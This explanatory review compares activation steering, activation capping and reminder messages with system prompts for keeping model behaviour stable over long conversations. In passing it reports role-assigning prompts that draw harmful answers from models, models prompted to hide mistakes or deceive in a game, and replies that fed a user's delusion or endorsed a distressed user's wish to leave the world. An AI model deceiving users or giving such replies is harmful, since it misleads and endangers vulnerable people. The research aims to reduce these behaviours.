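
### Twenty rounds with a prompt or an offset

Qwen3-8B had to bring one of five AxBench concepts, such as islands or mathematical operations, into its replies. The user opened each conversation with an ordinary question, then sent 19 follow-ups that would fit any subject but made sense only given the earlier replies. Each method had 30 conversations, with six different opening questions per concept. In one condition, a system prompt told the model to focus on the concept throughout. The other conditions replaced this prompt with changes to the model's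 activations. The offsets' length was a fixed fraction of the current activation's length.

A judge model rated each reply from 0 to 2 for the concept and for fluency. The table shows the percentage of replies that scored at least 1, averaged over the first three rounds and the last three.

| Method | Concept present | Fluent | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 91 → 71 | 100 → 100 | 91 → 71 |
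| Difference in means | 51 → 50 | 65 → 13 | 36 → 10 |
| Filtered difference in means | 95 → 98 | 98 → 83 | 93 → 80 |
| Linear-AcT | 66 → 59 | 83 → 76 | 52 → 37 |
| Nothing | 2 → 2 | 100 → 100 | 2 → 2 |

Linear-AcT rescales and shifts each number in the activation instead of adding a vector. The filtered offset is Xenos and colleagues' own method. It starts from the target concept's average activation minus the average over all the concepts, and keeps only part of it:

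v = P(μ(target) − μ(all))

The projection P keeps the directions in which examples of the target spread out widely and examples of other concepts don't. To find them, the method computes the matrix

A = S(target) − r · S(others)

and takes its leading eigenvectors. Each S describes how a group's activations scatter around the common average, and r sets the penalty for scatter in the other groups.

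The filter removes incidental features of the examples, such as their topic. In a separate test where about 90% of the examples came from one cluster of topics, the unfiltered vector's AxBench score fell from 0.565 to 0.306, while the filtered vector still scored 0.543.

In the long conversations, the system prompt's concept score fell by 20 points and neither offset's fell by more than one, as the persistence argument predicts. But an offset can evidently keep its influence while the conversation becomes useless. The ordinary difference in means made the model repeat itself, and by the end only 13% of its replies were fluent.

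The filtered offset finished ahead of the prompt, 80% to 71%, but each figure comes from 90 replies in only 30 conversations, so the gap could easily be chance. The judge also rated relevance only in the first round, so later replies could stray from the question without losing points. In single replies, where relevance counted, the prompt scored higher than the filtered offset on all three models tested.

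However, the researchers chose each offset's strength by how well it worked in the first reply, and a weaker offset might have stayed effective for longer. Each reply was at most 300 tokens, so the conversations contained at most about 6,000 tokens of model output, far less than the longest tests of prompts. Xenos and colleagues suggest that an offset may need to weaken over time in conversations of more than 20 rounds.

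### Repetition that builds up

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski et al., 2026) also found that a fixed offset makes a model repeat itself. In the experiment, the system prompt told Llama-3.3-70B to hide its mistakes or to be dismissive, and the offset pushed it toward honesty or compassion instead.

The honesty test has 20 scenarios of five rounds each. In one scenario, the model plays an agent that has published a secret access key, and a simulated user asks about a different part of the failure in each round. The compassion test has 40 ten-round conversations with a simulated user in distress.

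The researchers compared a fixed offset with two methods that act only when an activation falls short. Let p be the activation's extent along the honesty direction, and m the boundary that best separates honest replies from dishonest ones. If p is at least m, both methods leave the activation alone. Below m, the first method moves it to a fixed target well inside the honest range. The second adds

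2α(m − p)

along the direction, so the push is larger for activations further below the boundary. With m = 4, p = 1 and α = 1, it adds 6 and the activation ends up at 7, as far above the boundary as it was below.

All three methods maintained honesty and compassion to the end of the conversations. Coherence declined over the ten rounds of the compassion test with the fixed offset, but not with the other two methods. The fixed offset also caused the most repetition between replies. Conversations without steering became more repetitive too, but less so.

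The buildup may occur because the offset and the text reinforce each other. The offset makes the first reply more compassionate in a particular way, the model copies that reply, and the offset pushes the copy further in the same direction. A method that stops pushing once the activation is past the boundary would interrupt this loop.

Where the offset starts also matters. In single replies, the average honesty score was 93 with an honest system prompt and 24 with the dishonest one. Adding a fixed offset at every token, including those of the system prompt, raised the dishonest prompt's score to 75, while adding it only during the reply raised it to 38. Much of the effect therefore came from changing how the model processed the prompt. An offset added only during the reply doesn't change the prompt's stored keys and values, which makes an opposing instruction harder to overcome.

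### Drift without a system prompt

Training gives chat models a default character, a helpful assistant, and they can drift from it even without a system prompt. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction in activation space that shows how close a model is to that character.

The researchers studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. For each of 275 roles, from editor to ghost, they combined five system prompts with 240 questions to get 1,200 answers. A judge model sorted the answers by how fully they expressed the role, and the researchers discarded those that didn't. They then averaged the activations over the remaining answers to get the role vectors. The models also answered the same questions without playing a role.

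The role vectors' main direction of variation was very similar in all three models. Bards, ghosts and other fanciful characters were at one end, and reviewers and consultants at the other. The models' ordinary answers were close to the consultants' end. To get a measure that would carry over to other models, the researchers defined the Assistant Axis as a difference in means, computed separately at each layer:

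axis = mean h(default assistant) − mean h(fully played roles)

They then had three other models, Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, play users in four kinds of conversation: coding help, writing help, emotional support and philosophical discussion about AI. For each kind, they wrote five user profiles with 20 topics each, which gave 100 conversations of up to 15 rounds. The tested model had no system prompt.

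The activations stayed in the assistant's usual range in the coding and writing conversations, with only slight drift, but moved much further toward the role-playing end in the emotional and philosophical ones. This happened with all three models and all three simulated users.

The content of the user's latest message predicted much of the next reply's position on the axis (R² of 0.53 to 0.77, where 1 is perfect prediction), but little of the change from the previous reply (R² of 0.10). Requests for checklists or technical explanations kept the model near its default, while emotional disclosures and demands that it reflect on its own nature moved it away. Dilution of a system prompt can't explain this drift, because the conversations had no system prompt, and neither can length alone, because the coding conversations hardly drifted.

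In the persona tests by Luz de Araujo and colleagues, models drifted the opposite way, from an assigned character back toward the default assistant. An example conversation from Lu and colleagues suggests how both findings could hold. The user's first message cast Qwen as a broker of insider information. Questions about the broker's background moved the activations away from the default assistant, and requests for practical explanations moved them back. By the end, Qwen refused a request about fake passports in half of its attempts, although it had consistently answered earlier unethical questions. This is also consistent with the finding that personas faded more when users asked for recipes and travel plans than when they interviewed the character.

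### Limiting movement along the axis

To hold a model near its default, Lu and colleagues set a minimum for the activation's extent along the axis, a method they call activation capping:

h′ = h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

v is the axis, rescaled to length 1, and τ is the minimum value along it. If τ is 10 and an activation measures 7 along the axis, the formula adds 3 in that direction. If the activation measures 12, the formula changes nothing. A constant offset would shift both activations by the same amount.

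The cap's threshold, τ, is the 25th percentile of 912,000 sample responses. That was about the average for the default assistant, so the cap probably also slightly changes many ordinary replies. It acts at every token, in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

The main test used 1,100 prompts that assign the model a role to get harmful answers from it. Without the cap, these prompts succeeded 65% to 89% of the time, depending on the model. The cap reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on benchmarks of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Some settings raised the scores slightly. But the researchers chose the layers and the threshold by comparing many settings on these same tests, so the trade-off might be worse on new ones.

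The evidence for long conversations is a few case studies in which researchers replayed the user's messages with the cap on. In one, a user becomes convinced that Qwen is awakening and mentions that family members are worried. Qwen replied without the cap that the user was "touching the edges of something real", but with the cap it was more cautious and did not encourage the belief. In another, Llama endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind, while the capped model's reply identified the message as a sign of serious distress. These differences are important, but a few examples don't show how often the cap would help. The replays also don't show how a real user would have responded to the changed replies.

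The cap protects the model's default character rather than a developer's prompt. With a prompt that assigns the model the role of a pirate or a moody teenager, the cap might speed up the drift back to the plain assistant. With the cap on, Qwen still accepted the broker's role but refused the unethical requests or suggested legal alternatives. A developer could instead set a minimum along a direction for French or for a particular persona. Herbster and colleagues' threshold methods do something similar for honesty and compassion, though only over five to ten rounds.

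### A persona method called multi-turn

*Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* reports large gains in a setting it calls multi-turn, but these are weak evidence that a persona lasts. The method converts a backstory into learned input vectors and trains small adapters inside the model. It doesn't add an offset to the activations, and its input vectors compete for attention like any other tokens.

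In the main task, the model answers multiple-choice questions the way a particular respondent to a US opinion survey did. Some respondents, such as a climate activist who supports nuclear power, hold views that their backgrounds wouldn't suggest. The table shows average accuracy across seven topics.

| Model | Backstory only | One example exchange | Multi-turn refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.8% | 30.2% | 40.7% |
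| Qwen 2.5 7B | 28.1% | 34.5% | 37.6% |
| Mistral 3 8B | 27.4% | 29.3% | 38.9% |

The refinement trains the persona's internal state toward the correct answers, so the gain may come from learning what such respondents believe. Showing that the persona resists drift would require holding the training fixed and measuring accuracy as a free conversation grew longer. Some results were also unstable. On political questions, Qwen averaged 30.8% after refinement, with a spread of 23 points between runs.

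None of these studies compares a system prompt, a constant offset and the two together on the same instructions over many rounds. Xenos and colleagues tested the prompt and the offsets separately, and Herbster and colleagues set them against each other. *DIAL* comes close with its ten-round test, but it recalculates its change at every token instead of using a constant offset. Using the prompt and offset together could well work best, since adding an offset to the prompt often improved compliance in the single-reply tests of *Steer Like the LLM*.

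### When to send a reminder, and what to put in it

A developer can also counteract drift by adding text to the conversation. *Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which Llama-3.1-8B exceeds a word limit in the second and third rounds, as conflicting requests about style accumulate. Restating the limit in the fourth round immediately brings the model back under it.

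Leins and colleagues ran a much larger test, with 1,200 ADHD conversations in six conditions, designed to separate the effect of a reminder's timing from that of its content. Some conditions sent three messages on a fixed schedule. Others used an adaptive schedule, sending a message whenever a check between rounds 4 and 12 showed that the symptom score had moved about 4.3 points or more from its first value.

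The average score at the first check was between 26 and 28 in every condition. The table shows the final score for each remedy and how much the remedy slowed the decline once it could take effect.

| Message | Schedule | Median number sent | Decline slowed by | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0 | n/a | 7.6 |
| Two-sentence reminder | Fixed | 3 | 22% | 10.9 |
| Two-sentence reminder | Adaptive | 5 | 27% | 10.6 |
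| Full persona | Fixed | 3 | 35% | 13.2 |
| Full persona | Adaptive | 4 | 38% | 12.9 |
| Tailored instruction | Adaptive | 3 | 87% | 18.9 |

Adaptive timing had no significant overall advantage. It didn't save messages either, because the scores crossed the threshold so often. Leins and colleagues point out that an adaptive schedule can act only after the model has drifted, whereas a fixed one can act earlier.

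The content of the message mattered more. The full persona slowed the decline more than the short reminder did, a significant but modest difference. The tailored instruction, in which a monitor model described what to correct, did far better than either. It was never tested on a fixed schedule, so its timing could explain part of its success.

The other messages had only a temporary effect. On the fixed schedule, the score fell by about 5 points between checks when no message was sent, and changed by less than 1 point when one was. Some of this difference comes from the steep decline at the start, before any message. In separate runs with five messages instead of three, the overall decline was only slightly smaller.

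An offset has no such gaps, which is its main advantage over reminders. But the most successful reminder worked by fitting the correction to the situation. If the student had stopped fidgeting but was interrupting too often, the monitor could prompt for more fidgeting and fewer interruptions. A constant offset would keep pushing both behaviours in the directions chosen at the start.

Some text remedies add no reminder. Luo and Laban, for example, used a relabeled history that clearly marks which messages are each model's own. In conversations of up to 20 messages, it reduced drift in GPT-4o-mini's account of its persona's emotions by about three quarters of a standard deviation. A developer whose model mixes up who is speaking should probably fix that before trying an offset.

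### When permanence is a fault

A lasting influence helps only as long as the instruction applies. Suppose a user of the French chatbot asks it to draft an email to a landlord in London. With a written prompt, the model can reply in French and write the email in English, but a constant offset pushes every word of the email toward French. The software could turn off the offset for the email, but it would need a way to tell from the conversation when to do so.

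In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, a full-strength vector applied at every token kept a concept in the reply even when the user asked the model to avoid it. With a written prompt instead, the model mostly followed the user's request. A developer might want the vector's persistence for a safety rule, but hardly for a preference about tone, which users should be able to change.

Herbster and colleagues provide an unintended example of steering that interferes with a task. They had models play *Among Us*, a game in which two impostors have to deceive the other players, and steered only the impostors toward honesty. With the method that moves activations to a fixed target, the other players' win rate rose from 49% to 95%. This is a success for research on preventing deception, but it ruined the game for someone who wanted a good one, because the impostors were steered toward honesty even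 though their role required deception.

A threshold reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. On Llama, many tokens in ordinary benchmark questions fell near or below the honesty boundary, even though the questions didn't test honesty, so the fixed-target method kept intervening and the model's performance suffered. The fixed offset did worse, lowering scores on all three capability benchmarks at the strength chosen for the main tests.

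Constant offsets handle conditional rules badly, and they also lose the order of priority among instructions. A system prompt can ask for a cheerful tone but add that accuracy comes first. If each demand becomes a separate offset, only the offsets' relative strengths rank them. An offset also lacks the marker that models learn to associate with a system instruction. When a user makes a conflicting request, the offset pushes the model toward some behavior, but the model has no higher-ranking text to weigh the request against.

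Offsets also make mistakes last. Leins and colleagues warn that keeping a persona stable doesn't make it accurate, since the same method can just as easily preserve a stereotype. The risk is greater with offsets because a developer can read and correct a faulty prompt, but can't easily see that a vector also contains an unrelated topic from the examples used to make it.

Finally, a developer needs access to the model's activations. Leins and colleagues could send reminders to GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 without special access, while the long steering tests all used open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. Developers also have to find a suitable layer and strength for each new model, but they may not have to start over after further training the same model. Herbster and colleagues took their honesty direction from the original Llama and applied it to a version that had become less honest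 after training on risky financial advice. The fixed-target method raised that version's score on an honesty benchmark from 46% to 79%.
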